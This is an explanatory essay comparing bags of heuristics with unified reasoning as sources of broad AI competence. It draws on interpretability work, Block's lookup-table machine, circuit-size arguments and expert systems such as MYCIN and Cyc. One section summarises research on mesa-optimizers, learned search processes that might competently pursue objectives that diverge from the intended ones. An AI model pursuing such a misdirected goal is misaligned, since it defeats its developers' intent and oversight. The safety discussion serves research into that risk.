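# Bags of heuristics and unified reasoning as routes to broad competence

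## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A system can be good at many tasks because it stores many narrow rules, each useful in a few situations, or because it applies a few general procedures everywhere. Psychologists have asked for decades which describes human experts, and engineers have asked which to build. The question now comes up most often about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In May 2026 a model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. The researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) did not dispute that such models get real results, but they disagreed sharply about how. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects something closer to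 "approximate retrieval" of material from training. Their dispute is part of a more general question about how much a system can do with stored rules, and whether broad, superhuman competence requires something more unified.

### Three ways to add two numbers

A system could answer 47 + 38 by reading the result from a stored list of every sum it will ever need. A list that pairs every possible input with its answer is a *lookup table*. The system does no adding when it uses the table, but a table for all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 already has 10,000 entries.

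A system could instead hold rules that each narrow down the answer. Suppose one rule applies to any number in the forties plus any number in the thirties, and adds one point to every answer from 70 to 88. Another applies to numbers that end in 7 and 8, and adds one point to every answer that ends in 5. A third applies to 45 to 49 plus 35 to 39, and adds one point to every answer from 80 to 88. The answer 85 gets three points and no other number gets more than two, so the system outputs 85. Without the third rule, 75 would tie with it. A *heuristic* is a rule of this sort, which gives a good answer for a limited pattern of inputs and is not guaranteed to work outside it. A *bag of heuristics* is a large number of heuristics whose contributions add up to an answer, with no overall procedure that orders them.

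Schoolchildren learn another method, column addition. They add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The same steps work for numbers with four digits or four hundred digits. Column addition is a *general algorithm*, a single procedure that gives the correct answer for every input to a task, whatever its size, given enough time and memory.

The phrase "bag of heuristics" owes much of its current use to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to the way several language models do short sums. The paper places a bag of heuristics somewhere between a robust algorithm and memorization, as does *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (2025), a talk by Belinkov, who co-wrote the paper.

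"In between" is accurate because the three methods differ by degree. Column addition uses a lookup table, the hundred sums of single digits that children learn by heart. A person could instead memorize 10,000 sums of two-digit blocks and carry between blocks, which would take more storage but fewer steps. Like column addition, the rule about numbers ending in 7 and 8 works for whole numbers of any length, although it gives only the last digit of the answer. Methods along this scale differ in how many inputs each stored item applies to and how much the result depends on doing things in order.

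### One task or many

Whether a system solves a task with a general algorithm is a separate question from whether it uses one reasoning process across its many tasks. A software library may contain ten thousand exact programs that have nothing in common. A person who handles every new problem by recalling the most similar old one and adjusting its answer uses a single process throughout, with no guarantee that the answer is right. *Unified reasoning* here means a shared set of procedures that a system applies across many tasks, including tasks it has not met. Finding that a model adds by heuristics, or that it contains a perfect adder, would therefore not show whether it has a shared process for, say, planning a journey and finding a fault in a program.

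*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes in detail how broad competence could come from many services instead of a single reasoner. A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or proposing an engineering design. Drexler starts from human organizations, which already do what no individual can. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, and because these bodies of knowledge depend little on one another, people can learn and practise them separately. Combining them in one person would bring little benefit, and Drexler expects the same to be true of machines.

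To show how narrow services could add up to general ability, Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers a region, and the system sends each task to the nearest service. If a task falls in a gap between tiles, it goes to a service that develops new services. This takes more time and resources on first use, but it produces a new tile that covers the gap. Drexler argues that a system that can keep extending itself in this way already is general artificial intelligence, and that nothing in it needs to be a unitary agent.

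The tiles in this scheme need not be bags of heuristics. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry but still only translate. The components that match tasks to tiles and fill the gaps must also handle tasks that nobody foresaw, which is much of what unified reasoning means. The proposal seems to move some of the generality into the coordinating parts rather than do without it. Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2019 Drexler could point out that different networks recognized faces, played Go and translated French, but single general-purpose models now cover a wide range of tasks. A single model can still contain many specialized networks, however. Drexler gives the example of a translation system in which a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands, and these networks came to specialize during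 training.

### Why the answer matters for safety

The safety argument depends on a distinction that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good shape.

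Training a neural network is a search too, because a learning procedure adjusts the network's numerical settings, its parameters, until the network scores well. The result is usually "a network of highly-tuned heuristics" that, like the bottle cap, has been shaped for a purpose. But training might instead produce a second optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*. The worry is that its objective might match the intended one only during training. They imagine a system that learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate skillfully to the red objects. A misdirected optimizer can still competently pursue the wrong goal, whereas a heuristic that fails on unfamiliar inputs usually just gives a bad answer. A model that learns each output separately, as a lookup table does, can never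 be a mesa-optimizer.

When would training produce a search rather than more heuristics? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which demands its own policy. The learning procedure has a fixed selecting power $P$, in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. If it spends everything on tuning heuristics, each situation gets a share of $P/N$. It can also spend an amount $f(x)$ on a system that searches for itself, with power $x$, in whatever situation it meets. The power brought to bear on each situation is then

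$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The first term shrinks as the number of situations grows, while the second stays the same. If every bit of search took 20 bits of training to produce, search would be the better use of training once there were more than 20 situations. Training gains nothing from producing a search for tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules solve perfectly, but it plausibly does for chess and Go. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Where situations overlap, a heuristic tuned for one also works in others, so a bag of heuristics can cover more situations.

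The paper also suggests that developers might make learned optimizers less likely by training many systems on restricted tasks, and cites the services idea as a way to do this without falling behind in capability. If broad competence can come from narrow rules, it may come without a general planner that could pursue its own aims, but this reassurance is lost if competence requires unified reasoning. Even if narrow rules are enough, the reassurance is incomplete. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives rise to coherent aims, but concede that nobody knows whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Drexler also warns that capable services could strengthen people with bad intentions, regardless of how the services work internally.

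### How researchers look inside a network

Behaviour does not settle whether a system searches or applies rules, so researchers have to examine its internal workings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where an engineer has only the machine instructions and must work out what they are for. A neural network's parameters correspond to those instructions.

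A language model splits text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words, numbers) and gives every possible next token a score, which it turns into a probability. It computes the scores in stages called *layers*. Each layer transforms lists of numbers and passes the result on. A *neuron* is one unit within a layer, and its *activation* is the number it produces on a particular input. A neuron with a high activation pushes the layer's output in a fixed direction, which can raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others. A *circuit* is the subset of the network's parts that together carry out a task.

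Nikankin and colleagues illustrate the main tools with the prompt "226 − 68 =", whose correct answer is 158. In *activation patching*, they first run the model on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and store its activations. They then run the model on the subtraction, replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component matters for the answer. If the probabilities barely change, it probably doesn't. They repeat this for each component over many pairs of prompts and average the effects.

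*Ablation* means switching off part of a network to see what it contributed. Setting an activation to zero can throw the rest of the network into a state it never normally enters, so researchers often substitute the component's average activation instead. To check a proposed circuit, Nikankin and colleagues do this to everything outside it and measure how strongly the model still favours the right answer. They call the result *faithfulness*:

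$$F = \frac{S_{\text{circuit}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $S$ is the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score. It is measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the full model intact. A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and a value of 0 means it does no better than a model with every component averaged out.

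A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from the network's activity, such as which of 1,000 possible answers the model is about to give. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but later layers may not use it, so probing evidence is weaker than evidence from patching or ablation. All of this work takes a lot of labour, and Belinkov said in November 2025 that it had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models. The inner workings of the strongest commercial systems remain trade secrets.

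### The claim that heuristics are enough

The boldest answer to the general question comes from a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data, such as a rule that raises the score for "dog" when earlier layers have detected a dog's ears and snout. Each layer holds many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The post claims that heuristics are "all there is", meaning that they are a good description of what networks compute, and that networks cope with new inputs by combining old heuristics in new ways. It also claims, less confidently, that heuristics are "all you need", meaning that more heuristics and more ways to combine them will lead to general intelligence and beyond. It argues for this second claim on the grounds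 that larger models are more powerful and probably have more heuristics and more combinations of them, with no known limit.

The post accepts that a model may search or plan, but holds that heuristics would carry out the search. This position is hard to refute, as the post acknowledges, because anything can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited. The post also points to a bias in the evidence, since simple rules are the easiest thing for researchers to find. It presents as testable the claim that people will be able to understand the breakdown, which might contain between a thousand and a million heuristics for a single pass through the network.

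One reader replied under the post that this does not follow. A logic gate, the basic switch of a digital computer, is easy to understand, but a computer built from them is not. The reader wanted limits that could turn the intuition into a hypothesis, for instance that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others below it and influences fewer than five above. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before adding such limits, but expected the separate rules to at least be easier to understand than the network as a whole.

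A few logic gates can add one column of binary digits and produce the carry. Applied to each column in turn, the same gates can add numbers of any length, which is a general algorithm. The exchange did not take the example this far, but it shows that we can't distinguish a bag of heuristics from an algorithm by how simple the parts are. The difference is whether an overall procedure orders the parts, and a "bag" in the stricter sense has none. The looser sense is also of little use for safety because, according to the post, any high-level behaviour could emerge from underlying heuristics.

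### Four measures for comparing systems

Human experts, hand-written rule systems and neural networks have little in common on the surface, so comparing them takes measures that apply to all of them. The first is how storage grows as the task grows. The second is reuse, meaning how many different inputs or tasks each stored part serves. The third is what happens on unfamiliar inputs, and the fourth is the computation spent on each answer. For the three ways of adding they come out like this:

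| | Storage as numbers get longer | Reuse of each stored part | Unfamiliar inputs | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | a hundredfold for each extra digit | one input | no answer | one retrieval |
| Bag of heuristics | more rules for each new range | all inputs that fit a pattern | partial or wrong answer where rules are missing | one round of matching and adding up points |
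| Column addition | none beyond the digit sums and the carrying rule | every input | correct answer | one step for each column |

A general procedure is not always better because, as the last column shows, it needs less storage but more time to run. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same trade-off in training, with pressure for short descriptions favouring systems that search and a penalty on running time favouring heuristics worked out in advance.

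Most published tests only measure how a system performs on unfamiliar inputs, because this requires no access to its internals. Used alone, such a test can mislead, because a large enough lookup table could answer any finite set of questions correctly.

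## A machine that looks up every answer

Few people would call a table of 10,000 sums intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a table that could hold a conversation. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour. The best-known version of that view comes from a test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

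Judges are easy to fool, so Block gave his opponents a better definition than Turing's. Under this definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that no judge happens to make. He then described a machine that satisfies the definition but, in his view, has no intelligence.

### How the machine works

Because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour, the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who go through all of them and keep those in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers write what a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. They record all the selected conversations on tape.

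The judge starts the test by typing a sentence, A. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. Block also describes a smaller version, structured as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on, and the machine follows the branch that matches what the judge types.

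If the programmers have done their job, the machine has a sensible reply to everything. Block concludes that it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", so whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on the process behind it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, made a similar point in 1956 when they wrote that a definition of thinking must involve "something relating to the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses" (quoted in McDermott, 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*).

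Block rules out only one kind of processing as intelligent, the kind in which very simple steps run over an enormous memory. He does not require intelligent beings to process information as people do, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently. He admits that he can't say exactly what such processing lacks, but suggests that it may be the application of abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

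He also doesn't claim that anyone could build the machine. An hour's test might contain 100 sentences of 20 words each. If 10<sup>15</sup> sentences of that length make sense, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings of 100, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to hold for imaginary cases as well as real ones.

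### Who supplied the intelligence?

Block's first explanation of his verdict is that the programmers did all the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The man seems to play brilliantly, but his games are not evidence of his own ability. However, if programmers build in general methods for learning and solving problems, Block credits the machine with the intelligence it shows.

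In a footnote he goes further and argues that a table produced by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. On this version, whether the machine is intelligent depends only on how it gets from the question to the answer, not on who filled the table.

McDermott thinks it matters a great deal how the table was filled. If an actor playing Aunt Bertha types the replies live, the judge is talking to the actor. If a vast crowd of actors instead prepares a reply to every possible next remark just before the judge makes it, the judge is still talking to actors, with a slight delay. The crowd could work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually the whole hour, and McDermott sees no stage at which the judge stops talking to them. He therefore disqualifies any table that thinking beings have filled by acting out the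 conversations.

McDermott then describes a way to fill the table without them. Suppose that scientists have written a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, perhaps without her conscious experience. It runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating what it knows and replying. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, often speed up a loop by writing its steps out in full, so that "do A three times" becomes "A, A, A". Because the test has a time limit and the number of possible remarks is finite, a compiler with unlimited resources could write out the whole of Aunt Bertha's loop, with a separate branch for every remark at every stage. The result would be equivalent to Block's table. No step in the conversion requires thought or changes the program's behaviour. McDermott asks at which step the program lost its beliefs, if it had any to begin with.

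The lack of an obvious dividing line between the original program and the finished table does not prove that they are alike. There is no particular grain whose removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap, yet one grain is not a heap. Each step in converting the program to a table also moves some work from the conversation to the preparation. The original program works out its reply when the judge asks, using the same parts for nearly every remark, while the finished table only retrieves entries that each serve a single history of remarks. McDermott does establish the more modest point that a machine's use of a table does not show how much reasoning went into the table's contents.

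Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. He thinks the example even supports a form of behaviourism. Some oddities in the machine's behaviour are obvious, such as its inability to discuss events that happened after the programmers finished, or to reply once the hour is over. Block answers that a castaway may be intelligent without knowing the news, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

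However, people stop because they get tired, forget or die, whereas the table stops because it runs out of entries. Block concedes that people could probably continue indefinitely if one ignored fatigue, limited memory and the like. But he points out that saying this requires talking about mechanisms inside the person, which a strict behaviourist wants to avoid.

### The size of the table

Block's machine shows that stored answers could in principle match any behaviour of limited length. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses this against the claim that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. He generously assumes that two people exchange at most 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges is finite, so a program that passes the test exists, at least as a mathematical object. Anyone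 who still thinks a computer could never pass has to argue that the program would need too many resources.

Complexity theory, Aaronson's field, studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, $n$. Growth in proportion to $n^2$ or another fixed power of $n$ is usually manageable, but exponential growth, such as $2^n$, soon becomes unmanageable. A conversation table grows exponentially because each further remark multiplies the number of possible conversations it must cover.

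McDermott calculated how fast the number of possible conversations grows. He limited each of the judge's remarks to 500 characters and required the judge to build it almost entirely from the 10,000 most common words. That still leaves about 3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible remarks. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle, so the replies to the first remark alone would not fit in it. After 50 exchanges, the number of possible conversations has more than 17,000 digits.

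Even with Block's lower figure of 10<sup>15</sup> sensible sentences, eight remarks from the judge produce 10<sup>120</sup> branches, and a ninth brings the number to 10<sup>135</sup>. Aaronson mentions a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10<sup>122</sup> bits. By that estimate, no store could cover a ninth remark, even if each reply took up only one bit.

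The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has estimated how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of physics. He first based his estimate on the age of the universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also accounts for the time information takes to travel, which shortens the test further. A bigger store takes up more space, and answers stored too far away cannot arrive in time. According to his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a memorizing machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

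A judge who has had a sensible hour-long conversation can therefore rule out a complete table without opening the machine. Shieber argues more generally that a Turing Test can reveal the extra conditions that critics consider necessary for intelligence. This makes behaviour much better evidence about real machines than Block's example suggests, although it does not refute his argument, which needed only logical possibility.

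In *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?*, Levesque (2009) responds to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a book of instructions. Critics replied that the person and the book together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book and still not understand a word. Levesque returns to addition by replacing Searle's room with a simpler one, where the task is to add lists of numbers.

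Suppose each list contains twenty numbers of ten digits. Each of the 200 digits can take ten values, so a book that gave every answer would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Nobody could write such a book, let alone memorize it. A book short enough to learn would have to contain some method of adding, and a person who had learned the method and could apply it would know how to add. This assumes that the book always gives the right total. A person who memorized a short book of rules of thumb might get the right total most of the time without fully learning to add.

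A small program that succeeds must reuse its parts, but its size alone does not show what those parts are. Aaronson describes a common reply to Searle, that a compact program could hold a conversation only if it contained abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. He finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. Block considered a related proposal, that intelligence means producing sensible replies without an exponential growth in resources. He objected that human thought, too, may only postpone that growth for long enough to be useful. He also imagined a computer that predicts a philosopher's replies by tracking every particle in the philosopher's body. The computer solves the same equations however long the conversation gets, but Block thinks it is doing physics, not philosophy.

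### An adder with 200 entries

A table for adding two numbers of $n$ digits needs $10^{2n}$ entries, which is a million for three-digit numbers and $10^{40}$ for twenty-digit numbers. Column addition needs only a table for a single column. Its inputs are two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so it has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. Each entry gives the digit to write down and the carry for the next column.

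In 478 + 256, for instance, the machine first looks up 8, 6 and a carry of 0, which gives 4, carry 1. It then looks up 7, 5 and the carry of 1. The only other instructions are to move left after each column and to write down the last carry if it is 1. The same 200 entries can then add numbers of any length. Adding two twenty-digit numbers takes twenty lookups in the small table, whereas the full table would need 10<sup>40</sup> entries to do it in one lookup.

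The entries in the small table are no more sophisticated than those in Block's machine. The table can stay small because a loop feeds part of each result into the next lookup. A language model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering, can do the same job as the loop.

A little working memory can shrink a conversation table in the same way. McDermott imagines a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The full tree needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, although the branches differ only in the name. A program that stores the name in a slot can merge these branches into one. McDermott does not allow such shortcuts in Block's machine, because adding them is AI research rather than exhaustive listing.

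Block was more hopeful about shortcuts. Real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could make mistakes. He suggested a hybrid with relatively few branches and a "bag of tricks" like those of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and answering with stock phrases. This hybrid is much closer to a bag of heuristics than the complete table is. McDermott replied that nobody had made a realistic proposal for reducing the tree significantly without tackling the hard problems of language and knowledge.

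Large language models can hold long conversations with at most trillions of parameters. That is tiny compared with any of these tables, so the models must heavily reuse what they store. Either a bag of heuristics or a set of general procedures would allow this reuse.

### Why most functions have no short recipe

Addition compresses so well because its answers follow a pattern. In 1949 Shannon proved that few functions compress this well. A function that takes $n$ bits and returns yes or no has $2^n$ possible inputs. Each input can have either answer, so there are $2^{2^n}$ different functions. With three bits there are 8 inputs and 256 functions, and with six bits there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions.

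Now count the circuits that could compute them. A circuit here is a network of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. To describe a circuit with $s$ gates, one has to specify where each gate gets its two inputs, which takes roughly $2\log_2 s$ bits per gate when $s$ is large. Numbering the gates in a different order does not change the circuit, and allowing for this removes about $\log_2 s$ bits per gate. That leaves roughly $2^{s \log_2 s}$ different circuits. There are enough of them to cover all the functions only if

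$$s \log_2 s \approx 2^n, \quad\text{which gives}\quad s \approx \frac{2^n}{n}.$$

Circuits with far fewer than $2^n/n$ gates can compute only a vanishing share of the functions of $n$ input bits. A complete table has $2^n$ entries, so even the best circuit for a typical function is smaller than the table by a factor of only about $n$. With 64 input bits, a typical function needs around 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> gates. Adding two 32-bit numbers also takes 64 input bits, but it can be done with 160 gates, five for each binary column.

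McDermott applies the same fact to Block's tree. A few kilobytes can record which point in the tree a conversation has reached. But if the replies followed no pattern, the circuitry for getting from one point to the next would be exponentially large.

A circuit also has a fixed number of inputs, so an adder for twenty-digit numbers cannot take twenty-one digits. Adding numbers of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each size. One algorithm can generate all the adders, but some families have no such algorithm. Suppose the circuit for size $n$ ignores its input and always outputs the correct answer, yes or no, to whether computer program number $n$ ever stops running. Each of these circuits is trivial, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the question for all programs, so no algorithm can generate the family either. A system could likewise have a good circuit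 for every size of problem it meets and still have no general algorithm.

### What the size arguments leave open

A compact bag of heuristics could still exist for the tasks that people care about. Shannon's result is about typical functions, whose answers have no pattern to exploit. Language, physical objects and sums are full of patterns, so a single rule can cover many inputs. The last-digit rule for numbers ending in 7 and 8, for example, applies to one pair in a hundred. A bag of heuristics can also save storage by getting rare cases wrong. Real systems only handle problems of limited size, so a separate set of rules for each size may be enough. The human brain, which produces conversation, has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections between them, by Aaronson's figures. If the brain is an ordinary physical machine, some compact mechanism for conversation exists,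 whether it consists of heuristics or of something more unified.

Narrow rules fail on some tasks with a very simple pattern. One example is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A loop can do this with a four-entry table that combines the next bit with the running result. Suppose instead that many rules vote directly on the answer, and that each rule ignores at least one bit. Flipping a bit that a rule ignores reverses the correct answer but leaves the rule's vote unchanged. Over all possible strings, each rule therefore gives as much support to wrong answers as to right ones, and so does the total. The total vote cannot favour the right answer every time unless at least one rule reads the whole string. Rules that build on one another's results avoid this limit, as the loop does. This argument doesn't establish how many practical tasks are like this one.

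Aaronson considers the speculation that an astronomically large table is essentially the best any program could do at Turing's test. He knows of no compelling evidence for it, but sees little hope of proving or disproving it, because mathematicians cannot yet prove even much better-defined conjectures about computational difficulty. He later added to the essay a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate a human brain efficiently, but perhaps only with a program that no human could write.

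The same gap applies to training, which adjusts a network step by step and can find only the solutions those steps reach. A network may therefore learn a large collection of rules for a task that a short algorithm would solve.

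## Expert systems and Cyc: competence from hand-written rules

Before training could produce large collections of rules, people wrote them by hand. An *expert system* stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A separate component, the *inference engine*, selects the rules to apply. MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, came from Stanford University in the 1970s. It recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism.

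### A MYCIN rule at work

One MYCIN rule concludes that an organism is *Bacteroides*, a group of gut bacteria, if it is Gram-negative (it loses the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen. The rule gives this conclusion a *certainty factor* of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

To identify an unknown organism in a feverish patient's blood, MYCIN works backwards, starting with the rules that could identify it and checking the conditions of each. If other rules can settle a condition, it tries them; otherwise it asks the doctor. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a 1978 session whose opening instructions allow for uncertain answers. If the doctor is sure of the organism's stain and shape but only 0.8 certain that it grows without oxygen, MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the three values by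 the rule's own factor to get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Suppose a second rule, about how the organism entered the body, supports *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.7. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors $a$ and $b$, the combined factor is

$$a + b(1 - a),$$

which here comes to 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52, or about 0.84. Each further piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty, and the order of the evidence makes no difference.

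This works much like the points in the bag of heuristics for 47 + 38. MYCIN's backward search puts the rules in order, though, so MYCIN is not strictly a bag. The search procedure contains no medical knowledge, so it could run just as well on rules about another subject.

### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose the cases. MYCIN and eight people from Stanford each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for every case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

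| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators approved (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the safest conclusion is that it matched the specialists. The evaluators disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while four others wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. The hospital treatment also covered every treatable organism, but it used several drugs at once. In six cases, patients received two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

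Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to thoroughness, since a rare disease stays in the program once someone has entered it. Overlap between rules also helped. In one case a purple rash pointed to a particular kind of meningitis, but MYCIN would have recommended treatment for it even without the rash, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid. A collection of rules can therefore work despite missing information within its own field. The test did not go beyond that field, as all ten patients had meningitis. People had also already examined the patients and decided what to include in the summaries.

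### Six thousand rules that kept changing

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used an expert system called XCON to work out how the parts of a customer's order should fit together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

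Much of the turnover presumably came from changes in Digital's products, which would have required updates to any configuration program. But rules also interact when one rule's conclusion satisfies another's conditions, or when two rules recommend different things for the same situation. Someone who adds an exception has to know which other rules it might affect. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs, and although most never interact, the programmers have to find the ones that do. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

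### Just outside the rules

John McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognize their own limits. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quote him and show how the problem arises in a medical program. A doctor might enter the rule that a patient who answers yes to "Do you have x?" has x. The rule works in many cases, but it fails if the patient lies or misunderstands the question. The programmers can list subjects that people lie about as exceptions, but they will probably miss some, and the list will go out of date as customs change.

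The rule looks sensible to a human reader, who already knows about doctors, patients and conversations. The program has none of this knowledge. Lenat and his co-authors illustrate this by replacing the rule's words with codes, which would not change how the program runs. The rule then reads roughly "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, conclude F002(B,C)".

They proposed to connect such rules to general knowledge. An interview question is a kind of communication, and communication works only if the listener understands the message and the speaker wants to convey it. Answering also requires accurate memory. A program could negate each of these conditions to infer that the rule may fail if the patient did not understand, did not want to tell the truth or misremembered. A fact about communication, entered once, would then help every rule that involves a conversation.

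Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, similarly contrast early single-task programs with "deep" systems, which represent a subject fairly completely and can use the same knowledge for more than one purpose. Lenat wanted to represent all of everyday life this way.

### The plan for Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He argued that when people's specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant subject. For example, a doctor might think of an infection as an invading army and look for ways to contain it. A program could do the same only if it had a broad store of knowledge. This store would also make further learning easier, because new facts could build on similar old ones.

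Programs could not extract this knowledge from books, because writers leave out what everyone knows. Lenat and colleagues discuss two sentences that McCarthy had suggested: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader understands at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To infer this, a program needs, among other things, the knowledge that people must be alive to react to news and that news of famous people spreads. Lenat (1995) gave another example. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators.

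The 1985 plan for Cyc was to encode about 400 very different encyclopedia articles by hand, along with the common sense behind them. A larger staff would then add about 30,000 more, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. Lenat and colleagues estimated that this staff would need about 150 person-years, within a project of roughly a decade. Each new article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one concept per ten articles. In 1990 Lenat still expected that by about 1995 Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading.

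Lenat's 1995 article, *CYC*, reports that the project had already taken a person-century of work and produced about a million hand-written axioms. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, the interviewer noted that Lenat's estimate of the number of rules needed had risen from one million to two million and then four million. Lenat said his team had drastically underestimated how ambiguous people are, and that 20 to 40 million more things had to go in over the next decade.

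### How Cyc stores what it knows

Cyc's entries are statements in a logical language called CycL. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "people love their children", which in ordinary logical notation is

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big[(\text{is-a}(x, \text{Person}) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y)) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big].$$

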